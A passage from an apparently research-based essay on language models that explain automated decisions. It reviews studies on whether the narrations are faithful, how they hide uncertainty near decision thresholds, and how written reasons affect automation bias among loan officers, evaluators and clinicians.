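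The study found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness, all in the three less accurate models. Most put women or younger people at a disadvantage, but with age withheld, GPT-4o mini ranked the reasons less accurately for German applicants aged 30 or over than for younger ones. The paper attributes all 19 differences to plausible falsehoods, but its table lists the cause of six as unclear.

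Claude and GPT-4.1 showed no such differences, because they made few mistakes for any group, but what they mentioned and their tone did vary by group. In the law school data, Claude added a disclaimer that "your gender and race played no role in this decision" to 38 percent of letters to non-white applicants and 12 percent of letters to white ones. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their figure from 38 to 10 percent, so the label itself triggered the disclaimer.

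The letters could be at most 250 words, so a disclaimer left less room to discuss features. Claude's letters to non-white applicants mentioned 15 percent of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, and 28 percent when it didn't. The dataset has only three such features, so the difference is less than half a feature per letter. The paper also reports 17 differences in coverage for Claude, but many of these come from counting the same disclaimer separately as a mention of gender, of race and of protected attributes in general.

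GPT-4o mini made a more harmful mistake when it claimed that health had affected some students' outcomes, although according to the prompt the predictive model had not used health. It mentioned health for 28 percent of students in poor health and 2 percent of the others, and it made this claim in nearly half of those mentions. A student who read the claim could spend months worrying about an illness that did not affect the decision.

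The tone score ranges from −1 to 1 and is based on counts of positive and negative words. GPT-4.1's letters scored 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys in the student data. The gap disappeared when the prompt left out the student's sex, and relabelling girls as boys lowered their letters' score to 0.36. In a letter with 20 positive or negative words, the original gap amounts to less than one word. The word list was designed for product reviews, and the study did not test whether readers would notice the difference.

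Claude and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences between groups when the researchers withheld the protected attributes, though with 100 cases per dataset the study could have missed small differences. Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that poorer institutions will settle for cheaper, less faithful narrators. Cost seems a weak reason to do so, since even a letter from Claude would probably cost less than a cent at the prices they list. Privacy is a better reason, because an organisation can run a small model on its own computers instead of sending applicants' details to another company.

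### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models that people can understand directly instead of explaining black-box models. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because a perfectly accurate explanation would be equal to the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation method is right 90 percent of the time, a person reading an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the 10 percent that are wrong.

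Rudin also points out that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so a second model could make similar predictions from race. Someone using the second model to explain the first would tell a defendant that race was the reason, although the original model never used it.

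Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, which requires more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can read the whole model in a few seconds and see, for instance, that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Fewer entries also mean fewer typing errors. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, most forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

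Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black-box models when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. She concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies find it harder to profit from a model anyone can copy.

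Her claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong for explanations of single decisions. "Your savings exceeded the limit" can be a completely accurate explanation of one refusal without reproducing the whole system. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a more precise result about whether an explanation of one prediction lets the reader rule out any pattern of predictions for other people that the prediction alone didn't rule out.

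If a decision tree can have unlimited depth, an applicant's SHAP values put no limit on how it treats people who share no exact feature value with the applicant. The SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for people who share at least one exact value, and a deep enough tree can treat those people separately from everyone else. SHAP values become informative if the reader knows that the tree has a limited depth, so an applicant needs to know that the model is fairly simple before drawing firm conclusions from an attribution. The proof concerns what a reader can rule out with certainty, and a real model may behave much less erratically than the worst case. Günther and colleagues themselves consider such explanations useful for tasks like finding bugs.

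### Replies to Rudin

Much of the disagreement is about whether simple models are accurate enough. Rudin's claim is about tabular data with meaningful features, the kind used in most credit and welfare decisions. The credit results in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* look like a counterexample. On 6,517 test applications, logistic regression, a simple and fairly readable model, missed 473 defaults and rejected 570 good borrowers. The full system missed 364 defaults and rejected 40 good borrowers.

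However, interpretable modelling can do better than a basic logistic regression. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, argues that a dataset often allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, among which developers can look for an interpretable one. Pratama and Tseng did not try this. Extra complexity also helped them little, since a single random forest missed only six more defaults than their combination of five models. A random forest is still hard to read, so this result doesn't show whether a readable model could match it.

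Some of the most accurate models for tables are now large pretrained networks, which are especially opaque. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last step of such networks so that every prediction is a weighted average of known past outcomes. The modified networks performed about as well as the originals on 55 datasets. A lender using one could see which past borrowers had influenced a decision and by how much, but not why the network considered them similar to the applicant, because the earlier steps remain opaque.

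Simple models are not always an option. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that they may not perform as well as neural networks on images and sound, and that an organisation with an old or inaccessible system can only explain it afterwards. The Austrian phone company that relied on Dun & Bradstreet's score was in a similar position, since it could not rebuild the scoring model.

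*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's exact reasoning. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also recommends testing such explanations and limiting their use instead of abandoning them.

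This is a good defence of a tool for doctors, who can examine the X-ray themselves. It is less convincing for someone who has been refused a loan and has only the letter. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal and blames the budget but is really worried about losing influence. The budget may be a good justification, but finding more money won't change the manager's mind. A refused applicant is in the same position as the person who made the proposal if the letter gives a sensible reason that the model didn't use.

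Replacing the predictive model with a simple one removes errors in the attributions, because people can see from its rules how it reached the decision. The text may still contain errors, because a language model can misstate rules too. Rudin's example has only three rules, though, so a program could print the one that applied, and the court would not need a language model to explain it.

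## How uncertainty is lost in the text

An explanation can correctly state every factor and the direction of its effect, yet still mislead the reader about how close or how reliable the decision was. A narrow refusal and a refusal by a wide margin can have the same reasons, so a language model that receives only the outcome and the reasons can't distinguish them.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

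| Source of uncertainty | Example | A sentence that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| A score near the threshold | The risk is 0.51 and the lender refuses at 0.50 | "Your risk was too high." |
| A poorly calibrated probability | Of the applicants to whom the model gives a 30 percent risk, only 15 percent default | "You have a 30 percent chance of defaulting." |
| An optimizer that ran out of time | The best plan so far costs 1,080 euros, and the solver has proved only that no plan costs less than 1,020 | "This is the cheapest plan." |
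| An unstable attribution | A second SHAP run puts a different factor first | "The main reason was the loan amount." |
| An input unlike the training data | A model that learned from salaried employees scores a novelist who lives on royalties | "Your irregular income raised your risk." |

A good record contains the score, the threshold and the solver's bound. The other three uncertainties take extra work to find. Engineers have to compare past predictions with what happened to check calibration, repeat the attribution to see whether it is stable, and compare the novelist with earlier applicants to see that she is unusual. Without these checks, a narrator can't report those three uncertainties even if it has the full record.

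### A score of 0.51

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is 0.50 or more, and an applicant named Nadia scores 0.51. The average score is 0.40. Three factors raised hers: she has been in her job for only four months (+0.14), she has other debts (+0.10), and she wants a large loan (+0.06). Three lowered it: she has never missed a payment (−0.09), she has been with the same bank for eleven years (−0.07), and she has some savings (−0.03).

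The narrator receives the refusal and the three factors that counted against Nadia. It writes that the lender could not approve the loan because she is new in her job, already has considerable debts and asked for a large amount. Every reason is faithful to the attributions, but an applicant with a score of 0.95 could have received the same letter. Nadia may decide that she has no chance of getting a loan for years, when asking for slightly less might have been enough.

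Her neighbour Piotr has almost the same attributions and scores 0.49. The letter he receives praises his payment record, loyalty to his bank and savings. Anyone who compared the two letters would think the model's input described two very different people.

Adding Nadia's favourable factors would make her letter fairer, but it wouldn't tell her how close she came. For that she needs to know her score, the threshold, and how precise the score is. If training the model on a different sample of past borrowers typically moved a score by 0.03, she and Piotr could easily have swapped places.

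### Narrations of energy forecasts

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether narrations help readers judge a prediction. A model predicted one French household's weekly electricity use, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, explained 60 predictions using SHAP values. Such narrations had scored highly for plausibility, coherence and clarity in an earlier study.

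The readers in the five experiments were also language models, the same two that wrote the narrations. They made 2,730 judgments and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the comparisons below, they always had the inputs, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's average errors, with or without a narration:

| Task | Accuracy without narration | Accuracy with narration | Confidence without | Confidence with |
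|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| The same task, repeated for the control | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Recognise that a forecast from an abnormal input is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

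Narrations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. The error-size task may also have been too hard for any explanation to help. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 had a "medium" error, so a reader who always answered "medium" would have scored 48 percent, better than every result in the first two rows.

In the control, some judges read a narration that described a different week. Their accuracy was 45.8 percent and their confidence was 3.90, both close to the figures for the real narrations. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raised confidence, whatever the text said. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The real narrations raised confidence by a significant 0.14 points, while the mismatched ones raised it by 0.09, which was not quite significant (p = 0.051). In the first experiment, confidence rose from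 3.33 with the inputs alone to 3.92 with everything, but most of that rise came from the SHAP values and error figures.

The result for abnormal inputs is much stronger. The researchers altered the recent consumption figures so that cold weeks looked unusually low and warm weeks unusually high, then ran the forecasting model and SHAP again. The narrators described the new attributions faithfully, without indicating that anything was wrong. The judges recognised 30 percent of these forecasts as unreliable without a narration, but only 15 percent with one. On normal weeks, narrations raised the share of correct "reliable" verdicts from 95.0 to 98.3 percent. The narrations seem to have made the judges readier to call any forecast reliable.

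These results don't directly show what a person would do. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be misled more, since fluent writing tends to impress them, but a person who pays the heating bills might also notice at once that January looks too low. Both language models are now old. The confidence ratings are an especially doubtful stand-in for human confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four ways of measuring a language model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions, and the number the model wrote down was the worst calibrated.

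### What happens with human readers

The best evidence from human readers comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across their main experiments, 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model had assigned internally to each answer. Readers could not see this probability.

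The models' internal probability was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 75 to 78 percent of the time. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was 59 to 60 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. The internal probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

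People were more confident after reading long explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words, than after short ones of 24 to 34 words. They were least confident when they saw only a nine-word statement of the answer and the model's confidence. Yet they distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better with the long texts (54 percent) than with the nine-word ones (57 percent).

These language models were explaining their own answers, but they wrote each explanation in a separate step after choosing the answer, so their position was close to a narrator's. Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that once a language model has chosen an answer, it writes whatever makes that answer look likely. If they are right, a narrator that starts from "refused" will tend to write a convincing case for refusal, as the narrator did for Nadia.

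Later studies found similar gaps. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, a study with a co-author at Microsoft Research, gave 559 people ten logic problems and an AI assistant that was right on half of them. The text they studied was a language model's account of its own reasoning, so no separate decision component was involved. One group saw only GPT-5's answers and another also saw summaries of its reasoning:

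| | Answer only | Answer and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 |

The summaries increased trust without improving performance. People already overestimated their scores by a large margin without the summaries, which did not significantly increase it. A third group read full reasoning traces and did worst, solving 5.46 problems and overestimating their score by 2.44. But those traces came from a smaller model, and readers had to press a button to see its answer, so the length of the text may not be the cause.

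Text other than explanations can also persuade readers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether a claim was true after reading either a language model's explanation or passages from a search. Those who read the explanation were less confident in their judgments, whether they were right or wrong.

### Giving the narrator the margin

Designers can put the threshold, the margin and an error range in the prompt. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes an energy system that takes a similar approach, giving its narrator fidelity and stability scores as signs of reliability. But a narrator can receive a number and draw nothing useful from it. Lukassen and colleagues gave their narrators the forecasting model's average error, which didn't help with abnormal weeks because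 it measured performance on normal ones.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how language models put numerical probabilities into words. They simulated a predictive model that estimates the probability of an event, such as a flood, 100 times. Nine language models received the 100 estimates. Each chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

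GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood and always chose the same phrase for the same numbers. It scored 0.37 for certainty, and no other model scored above 0.40. The models mostly used phrases like "somewhat certain", whatever the estimates were. Giving the models summary figures instead of having them calculate their own did not improve the scores, so the researchers conclude that the difficulty is in choosing the words.

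The test for certainty was a little too strict. Models lost points for phrases they never used, even though the simulated estimates never varied much. For probabilities near one half, the estimates' standard deviation was between about 2 and 7 percentage points, so a model might reasonably never use "completely uncertain". The researchers also defined certainty by an assumed sample size. When they used the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, which is still too low to rely on.

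For Nadia, this means a current narrator could probably describe a risk of 0.51 adequately but might not convey that the true figure could be between 0.45 and 0.57.

### Fixed wording for probabilities

An ordinary program can choose the phrase from a table and have the narrator copy it. The same number then always gets the same words, and designers can check the table once instead of every letter.

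Steyvers and colleagues found some support for matching words to numbers. They had language models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose or fell with the wording. They then looked only at explanations whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these, readers' estimates were closer to the true accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers did not choose better answers themselves, because few knew enough about the subjects to correct the model. A loan officer who learns that Nadia missed by 0.01 can do more, such as ask for her latest payslip, but the experiment did not cover situations like that.

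Some words are poor choices for the table. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models what probability each of eleven expressions conveys. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but tended to give higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent on average and people at about 37. The average for people is misleading, because some take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others about even odds.

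Even better-chosen words cover wide ranges of confidence. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that various phrases could express. The two differed by an average of 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers gave high-confidence phrases lower values than speakers of the other languages did, so designers can't simply translate the table. The exact differences are uncertain because the study had only seven to ten people per language.

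A phrase that covers a range of 23 points cannot show that 0.51 is just above 0.50, so Nadia's letter needs the figures. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise number too much even when a system is well calibrated overall. This warning is not an experimental result, but it is a good reason to round the score and give a range with it.

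Readers may also want to know where the uncertainty comes from. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites fact-checking research in which people found an explanation of a model's uncertainty more helpful than a verdict with a number. Their finding it more helpful doesn't show that they made better decisions.

### Stating that no reason separates two options

Sometimes the accurate explanation is that there was no reason to prefer one option over another, as with the tie between suppliers B and C. When a program detects a tie, it can insert a fixed sentence saying that both plans were equally good. Without that sentence, a narrator may make up a difference, as GPT-4o did with the degree plan.

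The same approach works for other uncertainties. If repeated SHAP runs keep changing the order of Nadia's two largest factors, her letter can state that they mattered about equally. If an input is unlike the training data, a separate check can display a warning. Lukassen and colleagues recommend placing the warning before the narration, where fluent text is less likely to obscure it, but they have not tested this. The evidence for including such sentences is mostly examples of narrators making mistakes without them, rather than evidence that the sentences help readers.

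An American lender could not send Nadia a letter saying only that the decision was close, because Regulation B requires specific reasons. It could list those reasons and add that her score was 0.51 and the limit was 0.50.

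## Automation bias in operators who receive a stated reason

In many organisations, an automated decision takes effect only after a person approves it. A loan officer may read the reasons for refusing Nadia a loan before Nadia does, and can overrule the model. The organisation relies on the officer to catch mistakes, but decades of research show that people who work with automation often miss them. A written reason could make an operator more or less careful.

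### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the system missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes a *commission error* by acting on wrong advice, and an *omission error* by failing to act because the system raised no alarm. At Ana's council, a clerk makes a commission error by approving a refusal based on the outdated savings limit, and an omission error by paying a subsidy to someone because the rule engine didn't flag their forged payslip.

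*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a classic experiment in which students did a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

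Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attributes errors from automation bias largely to attention. Operators with several tasks spend less time looking at the raw data behind the automated task, especially if the automation has worked well so far. Both experts and beginners make these errors, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them.

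Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that greater reliability can make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee a system. A clerk who has sixty files a day to handle and has found one mistake in 500 may see little point in opening the next file.

Wrong advice can have a large effect even on people who could decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people more careful, but they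 still declined far less often than people without AI.

People can also trust a system too little. In an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who saw only an AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI would have done alone, because they sometimes overruled it even when it was 95 percent confident. A written reason that persuaded them to accept good advice would have improved their results.

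### How a reason can help or replace checking

Suppose the clerk reviewing Ana's refusal reads that her savings of 14,000 euros exceed the limit of 10,000. The clerk can check the savings against a bank statement and the limit against the current regulations in a couple of minutes. Without the stated reason, the clerk would have to work through the whole application. But the reason also makes the refusal look carefully considered, so the clerk may uphold the refusal without opening either document. The clerk may also overlook anything the reason leaves out, an omission error that the narration would have helped cause.

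Which of these happens depends partly on how hard the reason is to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task itself. In an earlier experiment she discusses, checking an AI's summary and explanation of a passage was as hard as doing the reading task, and people accepted the AI's answer. On this view, a savings limit is a good reason to give a clerk. An explanation of how seven factors combined to produce a credit score is much less useful, because the clerk has no practical way to check it against the file.

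Even before language models wrote them, explanations seemed to do little to reduce people's overreliance on AI, and *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites five studies as evidence. When the AI was wrong, people given explained advice still made worse decisions on average than they would have without the AI. The paper suggests that people mostly rely on mental shortcuts instead of analysing each explanation.

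Some operators may prefer not to know the reason. In Chan's *Preference for Explanations* (2025), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default risk to decide on real $10,000 loans from an American lender. According to Harvard Business School's summary, people avoid evaluating an algorithm's rationale if it causes them moral discomfort. A loan officer who suspects that a refusal depends on something unfair might find it easier to approve the refusal without reading the reason.

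### Screening applications for MIT Solve

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested written reasons in real screening work for MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises and receives more applications than its staff can comfortably read. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. Of the evaluators, 72 were staff, reviewers or affiliates and 156 were students. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

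Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the entry on each of five criteria, and the same recommendations with a written rationale. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each entry, creating the kind of time pressure that encourages automation bias.

The table shows how often their decisions agreed with GPT-4's recommendation, which the evaluators in the "No AI" column could not see:

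| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion, such as having no prototype | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment, such as overall quality | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the change came from the recommendation itself, which raised agreement by 19 points. The rationale added only 2 points overall, but 12 when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of judgment. Evaluators had the least to check the rationale against in these cases, because they could look for a prototype in the application but couldn't use it to settle whether the entry was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. The rationale affected experts and non-experts similarly.

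The researchers also recorded mouse clicks for most of the evaluators. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on factual grounds and gave a rationale, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. This fits the idea that a reason gives people something to check. For rejections on matters of judgment, the researchers suspect that evaluators relied on the rationale instead of looking more closely. The evidence for both ideas is weak, because evaluators chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more.

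The researchers used expert ratings of the entries to judge whether the AI improved decisions, but their conclusion has changed between versions of the study. In the version with the results above, evaluators with bare recommendations chose better entries than both other groups. In the 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, both groups with AI did better than unaided evaluators, and the rationale brought no further improvement. In the newest version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the researchers conclude that bare recommendations improved decisions but explained ones did not, and that the rationales led evaluators to reject many more entries that the experts would have passed. The rationale was no improvement on a bare recommendation in any of the three versions, but they differ on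 whether explained advice was better than none.

GPT-4 made the recommendations and wrote the rationales. It wrote its reasoning first, then a short explanation, and then the score that determined the recommendation, so the text could influence the decision. A narration is written after the decision and can't influence it. Operators see much the same thing in both cases, a recommendation above a fluent paragraph, so they would probably also defer more to a narration on matters of judgment. This is a greater concern for predictive models than for rule engines, which mostly apply factual criteria. The results on quality are harder to apply elsewhere because they depend on how good GPT-4's recommendations were.

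### Medical students who received right and wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested explanations on questions with known answers. They gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 cases each, with five possible drugs per case. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73 percent of the time, and divided the points again. Half the students also saw GPT-4o's explanation.

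| Average probability given to the right drug | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| When the advice was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations helped by 6.3 points when the advice was right and hurt by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because GPT-4o was usually right, the researchers calculate a net gain of 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would do more harm than good with a system that was right less than about 44 percent of the time. A generally accurate system can fall below that level on a particular group of cases, such as applicants unlike those in its training data.

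Students who had favoured the right drug before seeing wrong advice gave that drug an average probability of only 35.7 percent afterwards, even when the advice came without an explanation. With an explanation, the average fell to 21.3 percent. These students resemble operators who could have caught the mistake. Explanations helped most when students had started with the wrong drug and then received correct advice. The average probability they gave the right drug was 74.6 percent without an explanation and 88.4 percent with one.

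Wrong explanations also made the students more certain, and a doctor who feels more certain has less reason to ask a colleague. The certainty scale ran from 0.2, for points spread evenly over the five drugs, to 1, for all the points on one drug. After wrong advice, average certainty was 0.84 without an explanation and 0.89 with one.

Half of the students received a single recommendation, and the other half saw GPT-4o's two most likely drugs with a probability for each, such as 70 and 30 percent. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing probabilities makes explanations more dangerous, because explanations of wrong advice did 6.6 points of harm with probabilities and 3.1 points with a single recommendation. That difference is small compared with the margin of error, so it could easily be chance. When explained advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities gave the right drug 11.6 percent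 of the time, compared with 7.3 percent for students who saw a single recommendation. The students who saw probabilities did slightly worse when the advice was right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for hiding uncertainty from operators.

The students probably did better with explained advice than on their own. On ten earlier questions without AI, they chose the right drug 61.7 percent of the time. With explained advice, they gave the right drug an average of 70 to 72 percent. The comparison is rough because the questions and scoring were different. By a similarly rough comparison, the students with explanations did no better than GPT-4o, which was right 73.4 percent of the time. A hospital that expected them to catch GPT-4o's mistakes would have gained little from their review.

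As in the MIT Solve study, a single language model gave both the advice and the explanation, so it could generate arguments for whichever drug it had chosen. A rule engine's mistake is easier to catch when the narration is faithful, because the narration has to include the faulty reason, as the council's letter to Ana did with the old savings limit. An unfaithful narration can hide the mistake. If the letter had said that Ana's income was too high, the clerk would have found the income figure correct and never looked at the savings limit.

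### Explanations of predictions from tables of data

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, used tasks closer to those of a credit or welfare office. The 320 participants saw a table of facts about a person and judged whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, whose predictions were right about 67 to 76 percent of the time. For each task, three groups also read the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

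The explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy. People who read them followed GPT-4o more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. An exploratory analysis suggests that the more persuasive texts may also have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. GPT-4o again explained its own predictions. Everyone in the study had its help, so the results can't show whether explained advice was better than none.

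Evidence that confidence estimates work better than written explanations is also uncertain. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a study by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2 percent of an AI's mistakes after reading its explanation and 37.5 percent when they saw only its estimated probability of being right. The first version of the paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 the researchers changed the title and reported that differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The new abstract concludes that no single kind works best everywhere.

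In an experiment closer to a hybrid system, which Marusich and colleagues cite, Martens and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn a separate predictive model's SHAP values into short stories. People understood the predictive model's reasoning much better from the stories than from the raw values, but this did not affect whether their own decisions agreed with the model's. A narration may therefore be able to inform people without making them more deferential. However, agreement alone doesn't show whether people became better at spotting the model's mistakes.

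Explanations can also make operators suspicious without making them more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule an AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate, so an organisation that counted overrides as a sign of careful review would have been misled.

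Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, found evidence that the same explanation can both encourage and discourage checking. Their 200 participants classified prices with an AI's help. Some saw which features had influenced each prediction, though no language model put this into words. The researchers looked at cases in which people replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one.

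Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer such mistakes. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with more mistakes. A clerk who thinks of a refusal as the system's decision has less reason to open the file. The experiment controlled only who saw explanations, so the links with trust and responsibility are correlations that could have other causes.

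## Which readers notice a wrong explanation, and what helps them

Explanations tend to make people follow advice more often, right or wrong, but some readers are much better than others at catching a mistake.

### Skin diagnoses explained by GPT-4V

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a hybrid system in which an image classifier made a diagnosis and a separate language model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, explained it. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The main figures in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, match those in the 2025 preprint.

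In the first experiment, 623 laypeople each looked at 12 photographs of moles and judged whether each mole was a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or harmless. The classifier was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation: a heat map of the areas that mattered most, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a text by GPT-4V. Everyone judged each photograph twice, with and without the AI's help. Some judged alone first, and others saw the prediction first.

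The table shows how the AI's help changed laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points:

| What they saw with the prediction | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text helped overall because the classifier was right five times out of six. Compared with a bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the text would do more harm than good with a classifier that was right less than about 58 percent of the time. The size of the extra harm is uncertain, since each person saw only two wrong predictions and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.035).

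GPT-4V's misleading explanations mostly cited signs of melanoma that were only partly present or hard to see, and it rarely invented anything. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson could see in the photograph that the halves differed and feel that they had checked the diagnosis, but they would need medical training to know how much asymmetry matters. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study, also reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

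Three dermatologists rated whether the explanations described the photograph correctly. Their ratings do not show whether the explanations were faithful to the classifier, because GPT-4V could describe a real feature of the mole that the classifier had ignored.

### How well the physicians resisted

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible skin diseases for each photograph, without a short list to choose from. A different classifier was right in about 79 percent of their cases.

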